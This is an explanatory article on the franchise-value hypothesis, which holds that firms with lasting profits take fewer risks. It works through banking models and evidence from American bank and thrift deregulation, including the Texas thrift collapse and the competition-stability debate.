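# Whether profitable market power makes firms behave more safely

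## How profits could make a firm careful

The franchise-value hypothesis in economics is that a firm expecting large profits for many years has a reason to avoid gambles that could ruin it, because it would lose those profits if it failed. A firm that barely covers its costs has less to lose and may gamble more freely. Economists developed the idea mainly for banks, where franchise value is also called charter value, after the charter (licence) a bank needs to operate. The same reasoning applies to any business that one disaster could destroy, such as an airline or a chemical company. It is also relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

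*Peter Thiel on the Virtues of Monopoly* (Truth on the Market, 2014) notes that antitrust courses generally begin by assuming that monopoly is bad and perfect competition is good. The standard argument for that assumption is that competing firms sell more at lower prices, but this does not address safety. If thin profits make firms reckless, a policy that lowers prices could also cause more accidents.

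### Rent, market power and franchise value

Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into a bakery and could earn $8,000 a year from an equally risky investment elsewhere. The bakery must make at least $8,000 a year to be worth staying in. If it makes $20,000, the extra $12,000 is economic rent, which is profit above what it takes to keep a firm in the business. Firms usually earn rent because rivals cannot compete it away.

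Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above cost without losing its customers. Concentration is a matter of how few firms hold most of a market. High rents, market power and concentration often occur together, but they can come apart:

- A monopoly may earn little. The only cinema in a shrinking town has no rival and may still sell too few tickets to pay for the building. A regulator can also cap a monopolist's prices so that it recovers its costs and no more.
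- Two firms can share a whole market and earn no rent, if they sell the same product and undercut each other until the price reaches cost.
- A crowded market can contain one rich firm. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, note that competition forces most firms' prices down to cost, but that a firm with a better production process or unusually talented managers can go on earning more.

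Franchise value is the present value of the future rents that a firm forfeits if it fails or loses its licence, with a dollar due later counting for less than a dollar today. A firm can have high profits now but little franchise value. For example, a drug maker whose only patent expires next year may be the most profitable firm in its industry but have almost no future rents to protect.

Demsetz and colleagues measure a bank's franchise value by comparing what investors think the bank is worth with what it would cost to rebuild it. If the market values a bank's assets at $520 million and replacing them would cost $500 million, the franchise value is $20 million. The ratio of market value to replacement cost, known as Tobin's q, is 1.04. This measure is rough because share prices also move with investors' moods and with any help investors expect from the government.

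The same article separates rents that come from legal protection, such as a ban on outside banks, from rents that come from a bank's own efficiency or its long relationships with borrowers. Deregulation removes the legal protection, but a well-run bank may keep its other advantages and even grow at the expense of badly run competitors. More competition in a market therefore does not lower every firm's franchise value.

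### A firm with something to lose

The idea goes back at least to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, cite him as a forerunner of their argument about product quality.

They considered a product whose quality a buyer cannot judge before paying. To exclude other reasons for honesty, they assumed that no court enforces the seller's promise and that managers care only about wealth. A firm can then make a cheap version, sell it at the price of the good one and keep the difference. In the model, every buyer learns of the fraud by the next period, and nobody trusts the firm again.

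The threat of losing future sales does not deter cheating when price equals cost, because an honest firm in a perfectly competitive market earns no rent on those sales. Klein and Leffler conclude that such a firm will always cheat. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality, so the high-quality version disappears from the market. A price premium can bring it back if the present value of the future rents exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money" that consumers pay. The conditions for such a premium to exist are fairly mild. At a real interest rate of 5 percent, one exists as long as a cheating firm would not expand its output by more than twenty times what it would have sold honestly.

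In the model, high prices attract new firms, but this competition cannot lower the price because buyers take a low price as a sign of poor quality. Firms compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if they lose their reputation, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. Entry stops when this spending has absorbed the excess profit. Each firm then earns only a normal return but still has a sunk investment to lose. Firms can therefore have something at stake even in an industry that is not lucrative. The amount at stake depends on how far the price exceeds the costs a firm could still recover by leaving the business.

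Safety is often a hidden quality of this kind, since a passenger cannot inspect a jet engine. But in the model, customers punish the firm by no longer buying from it. A family living downstream of a factory cannot punish it this way if they have never bought anything from it.

Banks raise a further problem, because their owners invest mostly other people's money. Under limited liability, owners can lose no more than they put into the firm. Suppose a bank has 5 of its owners' money and 95 of deposits, which pay no interest. A prudent set of loans returns 104 for certain. A risky set returns 120 or 80 with equal odds, an average of 100. After repaying the depositors, the owners get 9 from the prudent loans. From the risky loans they get 25 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 12.5, because someone else absorbs the shortfall of 15 when the loans go bad. The owners therefore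 make more on average from the risky loans, even though those loans return less in total.

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because others bear part of the loss. Deposit insurance makes the problem worse, because insured depositors have little reason to leave a reckless bank.

Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, added the value of the bank's charter to the calculation. An insolvent bank loses its charter and the future profits the charter would have brought. Suppose the charter in the example above is worth V to the owners. Prudence then gives them 9 + V and the gamble gives them 12.5 + V/2, so prudence is the better choice if V is greater than 7. Without any charter value, the owners would need 12 of their own money in the bank, instead of 5, to reach the same tipping point, so in this example 7 of charter value has the same effect as 7 of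 additional capital.

In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz describe franchise value as intangible capital that can substitute for tangible capital. In their many-period model, banks compete for deposits by offering higher interest rates. This erodes future profits, and with enough competition the banks prefer to gamble. Requiring banks to hold more capital discourages gambling by putting the owners' money at risk. But capital is costly, and the cost lowers franchise value, which encourages gambling.

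Marcus found that the threat of losing a charter can lead a bank to extreme caution or to extreme risk, and that extreme risk becomes more likely as the charter loses value. He warned that deregulation could bring more insolvencies by letting in new competitors. Michael Keeley's 1990 study of American banks later examined this prediction with data. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, found it unsatisfactory that earlier work had essentially assumed a value for the charter, and built a model in which that value depends on the bank's later behavior. Banks in this model still jumped between extremes, so a modest loss of market power or a rise in interest rates could switch a bank from safe to risky. Suarez suggested that this might explain why trouble in American banking appeared so suddenly in the 1980s.

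### A firm that can afford care

Another argument is that profits give a firm financial slack, which is money it can spend on safety without endangering its survival. A struggling company may want to replace worn equipment but be unable to pay for it.

Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal, made a sweeping version of this argument in his 2014 book *Zero to One*. He compared Google with a restaurant that has dozens of similar competitors, and so pays minimum wage and puts family to work at the register. Thiel argued that Google does not have to worry about competitors in this way, so it has more room to care about its workers, its products and its effect on the world. "Monopolists can afford to think about things other than making money," he wrote. He conceded that Google's motto, "Don't be evil", was partly a branding ploy, but thought it typical of a business successful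 enough to take ethics seriously.

According to TheBlaze's *Why does one of the world's most successful entrepreneurs believe monopolies are...*, an article about the book, Thiel used "monopoly" to mean a company so good that no other firm offers a close substitute, and he excluded "illegal bullies or government favorites". A bank that owes its profits to a law against outside competitors would presumably not qualify.

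Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* suggests Bell Labs and Xerox PARC as the classic examples of what Thiel was describing. Rich, monopoly-like companies funded both research centres, whose work included the transistor and the graphical user interface. The review also raises the obvious objection that a monopoly is under less pressure to do a good job on prices, working conditions or quality. Thiel's passage does not settle which effect is larger, because it gives an illustration but does not compare how rich and poor firms behave. Research laboratories are also weak evidence about safety. Managers with spare money can spend it on inspections, but they may instead spend it on things unrelated to safety, such as a grander head office.

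Franchise value gives a manager who cares only about long-run profit a reason to be careful. Slack gives that manager no new reason, but it helps where managers already want safety, or where safety would pay for itself and the firm cannot raise the cash. For example, an inspection that costs 3 and prevents an expected loss of 4.5 is worth having, but a firm with 2 in the bank will skip it if lenders cannot check how the firm would use a loan.

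A company with plenty of cash in a dying market has slack but little franchise value. An airline with valuable routes and heavy debts is in the opposite position. Researchers can therefore look for the effects of each separately. If slack makes firms careful, safety spending should rise and fall with each year's cash. If franchise value does, a firm should become less careful when it learns that its protected position will end, even while it is still rich.

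### The basic condition

A few lines of algebra make the something-to-lose argument exact. A firm earns a margin m in every period, where the margin means rent. It discounts the future by d, a number between 0 and 1, so that a dollar next period is worth d dollars now. It can take a one-off shortcut, such as skipping a test, which gains g today and destroys the business with probability p before the next period begins. The firm keeps this period's margin either way. If it survives, its future rents are worth

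dm + d²m + d³m + … = dm / (1 − d)

The shortcut puts that sum at risk with probability p. A firm that counts only its owners' money therefore stays careful if

g ≤ p × dm / (1 − d)

If the margin is 10 per period and the discount factor d is 0.9, the firm's future rents are worth 90. A shortcut that gains 3 but carries a 5 percent chance of losing those rents has an expected loss of 4.5, so the firm turns it down. If the margin were 5, the expected loss would be 2.25, and the firm would take the shortcut.

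| Margin (m) | Discount factor (d) | Future rents | Expected loss at p = 5% | Gain (g) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 90 | 4.5 | 3 | Careful |
| 5 | 0.9 | 45 | 2.25 | 3 | Shortcut |
| 10 | 0.8 | 40 | 2 | 3 | Shortcut |

The firm in the last row has the high margin but less patience, and it behaves like the poorer firm. The condition is the same if the firm can take the shortcut in every period instead of just once, because the gain and the danger then recur together.

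At d = 0.9 the tipping point is a margin of about 6.7, so a fall from 7 to 6 changes the firm's decision but a fall from 10 to 7 does not, much as in Suarez's model. A comparison of very profitable firms with fairly profitable ones could therefore show no effect of profit on care even if the theory were right.

Now suppose that the disaster would also do 1,000 of harm to people living nearby. The expected harm is 50, far more than anything in the table, but the condition doesn't include it. This is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the firm and its customers. The firm with a margin of 5 takes the shortcut for an expected net gain of 0.75 and exposes its neighbours to an expected loss of 50. The firm with a margin of 10 refuses, which makes the neighbours safer, but only because the firm is protecting its own 90. It would accept a shortcut that gained 20, and would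 need a margin of more than 44 to refuse.

Lawsuits can make a firm pay for some of the harm it causes, but limited liability caps the amount. If a disaster destroys the business and the firm has no other assets, a claim for 1,000 takes nothing more from the owners.

Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, included an outside harm of this sort in their model. A bank's failure may interrupt payments between other banks, or cast doubt on banks with similar loans, and the failing bank does not bear that harm. In the model, when competition is intense and the outside harm is large, banks offer depositors higher interest rates than would be best for society, and so fail too often. Market power reduces this problem even though banks still ignore the harm to others.

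### What the argument takes for granted

The condition assumes that the rents last, that the firm would lose them after a failure, that they do not depend on the dangerous activity, and that the people making decisions share in the loss.

If the margin of 10 will last only ten more periods, the expected loss from the shortcut drops to about 2.9, and the firm takes the shortcut. Klein and Leffler describe an extreme case in which everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale. The firm will cheat on that sale, since no later business depends on it, so buyers refuse to pay for quality in the final period. The firm then has no future profit to protect in the period before, so it would cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Buyers can still trust the firm if nobody is sure when its last sale will be.

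The owners must also expect a disaster to cost them their rents. If they see an even chance that the state will rescue the firm and leave them in place, the expected loss falls from 4.5 to 2.25, the same as for a firm with half the margin. A harm that nobody traces to the firm may cost it nothing. Market power can itself make the loss of rents less likely, because customers with no other supplier cannot easily leave after an accident, and a government may hesitate to close the only company that provides something essential.

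This argument assumes that the rents do not come from the dangerous activity itself. Suppose a firm earns 10 in each period, and 6 of that comes from a product that carries a 5 percent chance per period of destroying the business. Giving up the product would leave a safe 4 per period, worth 40 in total, while keeping it gives 10 per period that may end at any time, worth about 69. The firm looks as rich as the careful one in the table, but it will keep the dangerous product. A prize, meaning a rent that a firm has yet to win by being first or best, also encourages risk if haste improves the odds of winning, because it adds to g, the gain from the shortcut.

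Lastly, the people who make a company's decisions may have different interests from the company. A manager who collects a bonus this year and leaves before the accident has no stake in the franchise. A manager whose career depends on one firm, however, may be more cautious than shareholders who own shares in many. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) examined franchise value and ownership structure together in banks and found that each affected risk.

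It is hard to test whether profit makes firms careful, because the two can go together for other reasons. Good managers may produce both, and so can luck. In a 1996 article, Demsetz and colleagues describe an imaginary lender, FirstRisk Bank, that has little to lose and so makes a risky loan to a technology start-up. The start-up becomes the leader of its industry, the bank grows rich from the relationship, and from then on it lends carefully. Anyone who looked at FirstRisk at that point would see a profitable, prudent bank, but not the similar banks whose start-ups had failed.

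Economists therefore look for natural experiments. A natural experiment is an outside change, such as a new law, that affects some firms and not others and so helps separate cause from coincidence. American banking provided several. Between 1975 and 1992, two-thirds of the states relaxed their limits on where banks could open branches, and banks in previously protected local markets began to face new competitors.

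## American banks and thrifts lose protected markets

The branching limits were one of several ways American law protected banks from competition. After thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s, regulators could refuse a new bank a charter if they thought a town already had enough banks, and federal law capped the interest that banks could pay depositors.

Some banks got around the geographic limits through holding companies, parent firms that own separately chartered banks. Banks used this form to grow quickly after the Second World War, until the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 made it harder (*Financial History*, 2023). As late as 1975, according to the Cato Institute's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, no state let an out-of-state holding company buy its banks, and only 14 states let banks open branches statewide.

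The interest caps gave banks cheap money. The Banking Act of 1933 barred them from paying interest on checking accounts. According to a Cato Institute article on bank deregulation, banks then had a legal monopoly over checking, so no outside firm could offer customers a better deal. A bank that lent out these deposits at 4 percent kept the full 4 percent, minus loan losses and the cost of running the accounts. The economist Gary Gorton thinks that these controls, together with deposit insurance, explain why banking panics disappeared for so long after the 1930s. The Cato Institute's *Moving Beyond Ideology* summarises his view that chartered banks did not innovate because they were already earning rents.

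The arrangement depended on low interest rates. Market rates mostly stayed between 2 and 4 percent from 1933 to 1964, then climbed well above that. A business with $10,000 in a checking account gave up $300 a year when other investments paid 3 percent, and $1,000 when they paid 10 percent. Other financial firms therefore had good reason to invent substitutes for bank deposits. Money market funds, for example, pooled savers' money, lent it for short periods at market rates and let customers write checks against their balances. Large companies also began to borrow directly from investors instead of from banks. In 1980 Congress voted to phase out most of the ceilings on deposit rates, which left banks free to bid against each other for savings.

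Savings and loan associations (thrifts) were also vulnerable to rising interest rates because they used short-term deposits to fund fixed-rate mortgages that lasted decades. When rates rose in the 1970s, a thrift could be paying 9 percent on deposits while its old mortgages still earned 6 percent. According to another Cato Institute article, this mismatch, which government rules had forced on thrifts, initially bankrupted the industry. If so, competition did not start the thrift crisis, although it may have affected how troubled thrifts behaved.

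### Insurance at a fixed price

Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933 to stop runs, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money before others do. For decades every insured bank paid the same premium per dollar of deposits, however risky its loans were. An uninsured lender would charge a reckless bank more, but an insured depositor has no reason to, and under a fixed premium the insurer doesn't either.

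In the earlier example of a bank with 5 of its owners' money and 95 of deposits, the risky loans left a shortfall of 15 half the time, which costs the insurer 7.5 on average. With a fixed premium, the owners get an average of 12.5 from the risky loans, compared with 9 from prudent ones. If the insurer charged the bank 7.5 for taking this risk, the owners' average payoff from the risky loans would drop to 5.

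Deposit insurance is worth most to the owners of a bank that has already lost its capital. Thomson described a case from 1985 in *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares*. By its own books, Beverly Hills Savings and Loan in California owed $58 million more than it owned, yet investors still valued its shares at $19 million about a month before regulators took control. Investors had some reason to value the shares because the government was letting insolvent thrifts stay open. Shareholders would keep the gains if the thrift recovered, while the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured thrift deposits, would bear the loss if it got worse.

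Fixed-price deposit insurance had existed for about fifty years before it caused serious trouble, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The Minneapolis Fed's *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance* attributes the trouble to Congress and regulators relaxing the rules on banks during the 1980s without reforming the insurance. Looser rules gave banks more ways to gamble, and competition may also have given them more reason to do so, as Marcus had warned.

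### Charter values and the behaviour of large banks

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested this idea by asking first whether competition had lowered the value of bank charters, and then whether banks with less valuable charters ran a higher risk of default. A bank can raise that risk by making riskier loans or by holding less capital to absorb losses. The 1988 working paper of the same title gives the sample as 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Pooling the data let Keeley compare different banks in the same year and the same bank in different years.

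He measured market power by the market-to-book ratio, which is the market value of a bank's assets divided by their book value. It is a version of Tobin's q, which divides by replacement cost instead. He estimated the market value by adding the stock market value of the bank's shares to the book value of its debts. A bank with 100 of assets and 95 of debts on its books, and shares worth 8, has a ratio of 1.03.

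Furlong and Kwan (2006), in *Sources of Bank Charter Value*, report Keeley's results for the first step. The average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. Charter values tended to fall in states that let their own banks branch more freely, but Keeley found no statistically significant effect when states admitted banks from elsewhere. Keeley's study made famous the idea that competition destroyed charter value, but its evidence for that idea is mixed.

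The comparison between states is important because banks had many other problems in these years. In testimony to Congress, the Federal Reserve listed a collapse in oil prices, back-to-back recessions and volatile interest rates alongside growing competition. A national recession could both lower charter values and increase risk, without either causing the other. It is less likely to explain why charter values fell specifically in states that had just changed their branching laws.

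For the second step, Keeley looked at banks' capital and the interest they paid on large certificates of deposit, fixed-term deposits too big for deposit insurance to cover in full. Depositors who could lose money demand a higher rate from a bank they think might fail. Banks with higher market-to-book ratios held more capital relative to their assets, valued at market prices, and paid lower rates on these deposits. Both results fit the franchise-value hypothesis.

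However, the capital result is partly arithmetic. Suppose the shares of the bank in the example rise from 8 to 13 because investors expect higher profits. Its market-to-book ratio rises from 1.03 to 1.08, and its capital, valued at market prices, rises from about 8 percent of assets to 12 percent. The bank looks better capitalised, although its managers have done nothing. The deposit rates are better evidence because outsiders with money at stake set them. But those outsiders may accept a lower rate because a valuable charter gives the bank something to sell in an emergency, rather than because the bank has chosen safer loans.

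Demsetz and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from 1986 to 1994. Banks with high franchise value held more capital and had less risky portfolios.

### What the market-to-book ratio measures

Good management is one of several things that can raise a bank's market-to-book ratio, and it can also make the bank safer. Furlong and Kwan found that efficient banks had consistently higher charter values between 1986 and 2003.

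Deposit insurance is another. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, separates the market value of a bank into four parts:

- the book value of its assets
- the rents it earns on those assets
- the rents it expects from future business
- the value of the government's guarantee to depositors.

Franchise value consists only of the two rents, but the market-to-book ratio also includes the value of the guarantee. Shares of Beverly Hills Savings and Loan had value mainly because of the guarantee. Since the guarantee is worth most to a risky bank, this error should make high-ratio banks look riskier than banks with the same true franchise value. It would tend to hide the relationship Keeley found, so it does not explain his result.

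Other errors bias the results towards his conclusion. Bad loans reduce a bank's profits and market value, so a study that measures risk by bad loans will find that low-ratio banks are riskier even if all the banks had made the same choices. Gan notes that earlier studies disagreed. Two of them, by Galloway and colleagues and by Saunders and Wilson, got different answers in different periods. Gorton and Rosen found that the choices of well-capitalised banks did not fit the franchise-value explanation.

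The link between charter value and bank risk-taking was also weaker in later data. Furlong and Kwan (2005) re-examined it for 1986 to 2003 in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*. Charter values hit a low around 1990, when more than half of publicly traded bank holding companies were worth less than their book value, and then rose strongly. Charter value restrained risk in the earlier years, when it was low on average, but the effect weakened as charter values rose. The recovery therefore did less to make banks careful than a constant relationship would predict.

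Furlong and Kwan suggest that other restraints had taken over. Banks held much more capital by then, and a 1991 law had introduced insurance premiums that depended on risk and required regulators to step in earlier at weak banks. When owners have a lot of their own money at stake and gambling raises their premiums, the prospect of losing a valuable charter adds less restraint.

A tipping point like the one described earlier would produce the same result if most banks had moved well past it. Jokipii (2009) argues that the relationship may change direction. A bank whose charter is losing value builds up more capital to protect what is left, but stops doing so once the value falls below some threshold and little remains to protect. If so, the average effect in a study depends on how many of its banks fall on each side of the threshold, which may be one reason results vary from period to period.

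### Texas thrifts after the property collapse

Gan tried to avoid these problems by studying a sudden shock. In the models of Marcus and Suarez, lenders jump between extreme caution and extreme risk, which economists call a "bang-bang" strategy. Gan relied on this jump, which should appear when a lender has just lost its current profits.

A simple example shows why a thrift might take either no risk or as much as it can. Suppose a thrift has assets worth 100 and owes its depositors 100, so its owners' only stake is future profits worth F. If the thrift takes no risk, it survives and they keep F. If it makes a bet that wins or loses an amount s with equal odds, it fails half the time, and the owners can expect F/2 + s/2. Any bet, however small, carries the same 50% chance of failure, so a thrift that bets at all should bet as much as it can. If the largest possible bet is 20, the thrift should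 play safe when F is above 20 and bet the full 20 when F is below it.

A shock should therefore make thrifts with good prospects safer and the others riskier. Gan tested whether the relationship between franchise value and risk became steeper after the shock. This is more reliable than comparing thrifts with high and low franchise value at one moment, because an error that affects the data equally before and after the shock cancels out.

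A shock hit Texas thrifts in the mid-1980s. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a new federal tax law made property a less attractive investment. Prices for office buildings in the Southwest fell 30 percent between 1985 and 1987. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30 percent below their 1984 level. The average Texas thrift went from a profit of 0.22 percent of its assets in 1984 to a loss of about the same size in 1986. This was a natural experiment because the thrifts controlled neither oil prices nor tax law.

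Thrifts also suited the test because their markets were local. A thrift's market power depended mostly on how many rivals it had in its town, which Gan could count. She measured franchise value by each thrift's 1984 profits, and predicted those profits partly from the number of thrifts in its town.

She chose two measures of risk that managers could control. The first was direct investment in property. Thrifts often put a small sum, perhaps $1,000, into a partnership with a developer and then made large, risky loans to the project, so a small direct investment could indicate much greater risk. The second was brokered deposits, which brokers gathered from savers across the country and placed in large bundles. Texas thrifts paid up to 1.5 percentage points more than the national average for this money, so they needed high-yielding and usually risky investments to break even.

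| Average share of assets | 1984 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct property investment, Texas | 0.96% | 2.28% |
| Direct property investment, rest of US | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits, Texas | 3.96% | 7.68% |
| Brokered deposits, rest of US | 1.40% | 1.14% |

Risk roughly doubled in Texas by both measures and changed little elsewhere. Texas thrifts also came to differ more from one another. The gap in brokered deposits between thrifts at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from about 12 percent of assets to 24 percent in Texas, while it stayed at about 3 percent in the rest of the country.

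Both steps of the franchise-value argument held in the cities. Thrifts with fewer local rivals earned more in 1984, although Gan's full model explained only about 6 percent of the variation in city thrifts' profits. The less profitable thrifts were then more likely to increase their risk. Among the thrifts that survived to 1987, one with a predicted return one percentage point higher was about 32 percentage points less likely to increase its direct property investment. Most thrifts' predicted returns differed by much less than one point.

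The relationship also became steeper, as the theory predicted. In 1986 and 1987, compared with the other years between 1984 and 1989, a predicted return one point higher went with a direct property share lower by about 0.6 percent of assets. The result for brokered deposits was weaker and was statistically significant only after Gan allowed for how indebted each thrift was. She found no such effects among rural thrifts, which the property collapse seems to have largely spared. That supports her reading, because a flaw in the method would probably have produced similar effects there too.

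The study is good evidence that franchise value affects how firms respond to a crisis. It is weaker evidence about ordinary times, because Gan found no significant relationship between the level of franchise value and the level of risk outside the shock. Franchise value was also a poor predictor of which thrifts would fail. The 26 that failed had about the same predicted profitability as the others, perhaps because regulators let some thrifts that had gambled stay open.

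The results for large thrifts were different. Five of the 14 with more than $1 billion in assets failed, compared with 10 percent of the whole sample. In the main test on property investment, higher franchise value did not restrain them, as one would expect if they thought the government would not dare to close them. But the difference disappeared when Gan looked only at survivors, and 14 firms are too few to settle the question.

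Supervision in Texas was also unusually weak. Gan cites research showing that regulators did not examine most of the state's thrifts at all between 1983 and 1985. Franchise value may have mattered so much there because little else kept the thrifts from taking risks. That would fit Furlong and Kwan's finding that it mattered less after regulation improved.

### Using deposit-rate ceilings to preserve rents

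If rents discourage gambling, a regulator could create them on purpose. In 2000, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz proposed doing this by capping the interest banks may pay on deposits. In their model, bidding for deposits erodes franchise value, and a cap limits that bidding.

For example, the bank with 95 of deposits earns 4 a year from prudent loans before it pays any interest. If it pays depositors 2 in total, its owners keep 2 a year, ignoring what their own 5 could earn elsewhere. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, those future profits are worth 18. When the bank paid no interest, its charter had to be worth more than 7 to prevent gambling. Now the charter must be worth more than 9, because a bank that gambles and loses does not pay the 2 of interest itself. Since the charter is worth 18, the bank stays prudent.

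Suppose competition pushes the interest up to 3.5. The owners then keep only 0.5 a year, so the charter is worth 4.5, below the new threshold of 10.5, and the bank gambles. The bank starts to gamble when its interest bill rises above 2.9, or about 3 percent on the deposits. A ceiling at or below that rate would keep this bank prudent without requiring its owners to put in more money.

Hellmann and his co-authors found that capital requirements alone could make banks prudent, but at an unnecessarily high cost. Adding a ceiling on deposit rates could make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

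In their model, a ceiling on deposit rates can help even when it is above the rate that banks normally pay. A bank that plans to gamble wants as many deposits as it can get, because it keeps the gains while the insurer covers the losses. The quickest way to attract them is to offer higher rates than other banks, much as Texas thrifts did for brokered deposits. A ceiling prevents this, though it may never constrain prudent banks.

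Creating rents has drawbacks that this model leaves out. Gan points out that banks with market power charge more for loans, pay less on deposits and tend to be less efficient, so customers pay for part of the added stability. Ceilings on deposit rates also work only if savers have nowhere better to put their money. The American ceilings lost much of their effect in the 1970s, when savers could earn far more in money market funds, which the ceilings did not cover.

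## Later tests of competition and risk in banking

In the models of Marcus, Suarez, and Hellmann and his co-authors, a bank chooses how risky its loans are. But a loan's risk also depends on what the borrower does with the money. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that this can reverse the usual conclusion, so that banks become riskier as their markets become more concentrated.

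Economists now distinguish two views of how competition affects bank risk. According to the competition-fragility view, competition erodes banks' charter values, so they take more risks. According to the competition-stability view, competition lowers loan rates, which makes borrowers, and therefore banks, safer.

### Borrowers who gamble

A bank with few rivals can charge higher interest on loans. The borrower then keeps less of the profit if a project succeeds, but limited liability still caps the loss if it fails. This makes projects with a bigger payoff and a higher chance of failure more attractive to the borrower.

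Suppose a business borrows 100 from a bank and can choose between two projects. The safe one returns 126 for certain. The risky one returns 130 four times in five and 80 otherwise, an average of 120. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the owner keeps 21 from the safe project and an average of 20 from the risky one. At 20 percent, the owner keeps 6 from the safe project and an average of 8 from the risky one, and so chooses the risky one. The bank still prefers the higher rate, because it collects an average of 112 instead of 105, but competition would stop it from charging that much.

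Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, pointed out that lower rates, while reducing defaults, also reduce what a bank earns from borrowers who repay. A bank can use that income to cover losses on bad loans, because its loans rarely all fail together. In their model, the risk of bank failure usually follows a U-shape, falling as competition first increases and then rising as it increases further.

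For example, suppose a bank has no capital and loses half of each loan that defaults. It fails if those losses exceed its margin.

| Competition | Margin per 100 lent | Defaults the margin can cover | Defaults in a bad year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 6 | 12% | 15% | Fails |
| Moderate | 3 | 6% | 5% | Survives |
| Intense | 1 | 2% | 3% | Fails |

If this is right, one study could correctly find that a second bank made banking safer in a town, and another that a tenth bank made it riskier in a city.

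### Careful banks that still fail

Competition can also make a bank more careful and yet more likely to fail. Arping (2014), in *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?*, modelled banks that compete for deposits. When a bank has to pay depositors more, its margin shrinks and a smaller loss can ruin it. That threat may lead the bank to check its borrowers more carefully, but its charter is also worth less, which gives it less reason to be careful. Either effect can be stronger. The bank fails more often in both cases, because extra care never fully makes up for the thinner margin.

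Suppose a bank earns a margin of 9 before loan losses, and those losses are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. It has a 10 percent chance of losing more than it earns and failing. Stricter lending would narrow the range of losses to between 0 and 8 and remove that risk, but the bank may decide that this isn't worth the cost. If competition then cuts the margin to 7, the chance of failure rises to 30 percent, and stricter lending would lower it to 12.5 percent. Stricter lending now reduces the chance of failure by 17.5 percentage points instead of 10, so the bank may adopt it. Its loans would then be safer than before, but its chance of failure would be 12.5 percent instead of 10.

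Arping warns that a regulator who saw only the safer loans might wrongly conclude that the bank had become safer. Capital adds to the effect because very profitable banks in the model build up extra capital to protect their charters, while banks in highly competitive markets hold as little as they can. Arping cites a 2009 study by Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss that found a similar pattern. Banks with market power could have riskier loans but tended to be less fragile, partly because they held more capital.

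### Profits that make it easier to borrow

Many banks with exceptionally valuable franchises lost heavily on new financial instruments in the 2008 crisis. In *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks*, Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2014) asked why having so much to lose had not stopped them. They argued that a profitable bank can borrow more, because its solid core business persuades creditors to lend it money for risky investments on the side. Older models had missed this because they treated the size of a bank's investments as fixed and let only the riskiness vary.

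Suppose creditors insist that the owners keep at least 3 at stake in the core business, and lend 10 for each unit of its value above that. A bank with a core business worth 4 can borrow 10, and a bank with one worth 10 can borrow 70. Both can buy securities that earn 1 percent after interest in 19 years out of 20 but lose half their value in the other year, which ruins the bank. The poorer bank would gain an average of about 0.1 a year and face an expected loss of 0.2, so it declines. The richer bank's average gain would be seven times as large, at about 0.67, but its expected loss would be only two and a half times as large, at 0.5, so it buys the securities.

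In *Bank Profitability, Leverage Constraints, and Risk-Taking*, a later version of the model, Martynova and colleagues (2019) found that banks also take more of this risk when they can fund it with senior debt, such as short-term loans backed by securities. Senior lenders have first claim on a failing bank's assets, so they have less reason to worry about what it does.

### What happened when states let rivals in

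The strongest evidence for the competition-stability view comes from the branching reforms that began in the 1970s. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998), in *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency*, found that loan losses and operating costs fell sharply after states let banks branch statewide, and fell less after states admitted banks from other states. Banks passed most of the cost savings on to borrowers through lower loan rates, according to *The Benefits of Branching* (1997), an article in a New York Fed journal.

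Boyd and de Nicoló would predict lower loan rates and smaller losses, but Jayaratne and Strahan explain the improvement differently. Branching limits had kept well-run banks small, and those banks took business from worse ones once the limits were gone. Competition can therefore make a banking system safer even if it makes no individual bank more careful. Suppose a good bank loses 0.5 percent of its loans and a bad one loses 1.5 percent. If the good bank's share of lending grows from half to three-quarters, average losses fall from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, although neither bank has changed how it lends.

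Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, noted that something else about a state, such as a recovering economy, might have affected both the date of its reform and the losses of its banks. They therefore compared banks in the same state and year. For each bank, they worked out which other states' banks could enter its market and how far away those states were. When California opened its market to Arizona banks, for instance, banks in southern California faced more new competition than banks in northern California.

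Their sample covered 446 bank holding companies between 1987 and 1995. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day and how far it fell on its worst days. Moving a bank from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised both measures by about 50 percent. Competition also lowered profits and charter values, and banks earned more of their income from activities other than lending.

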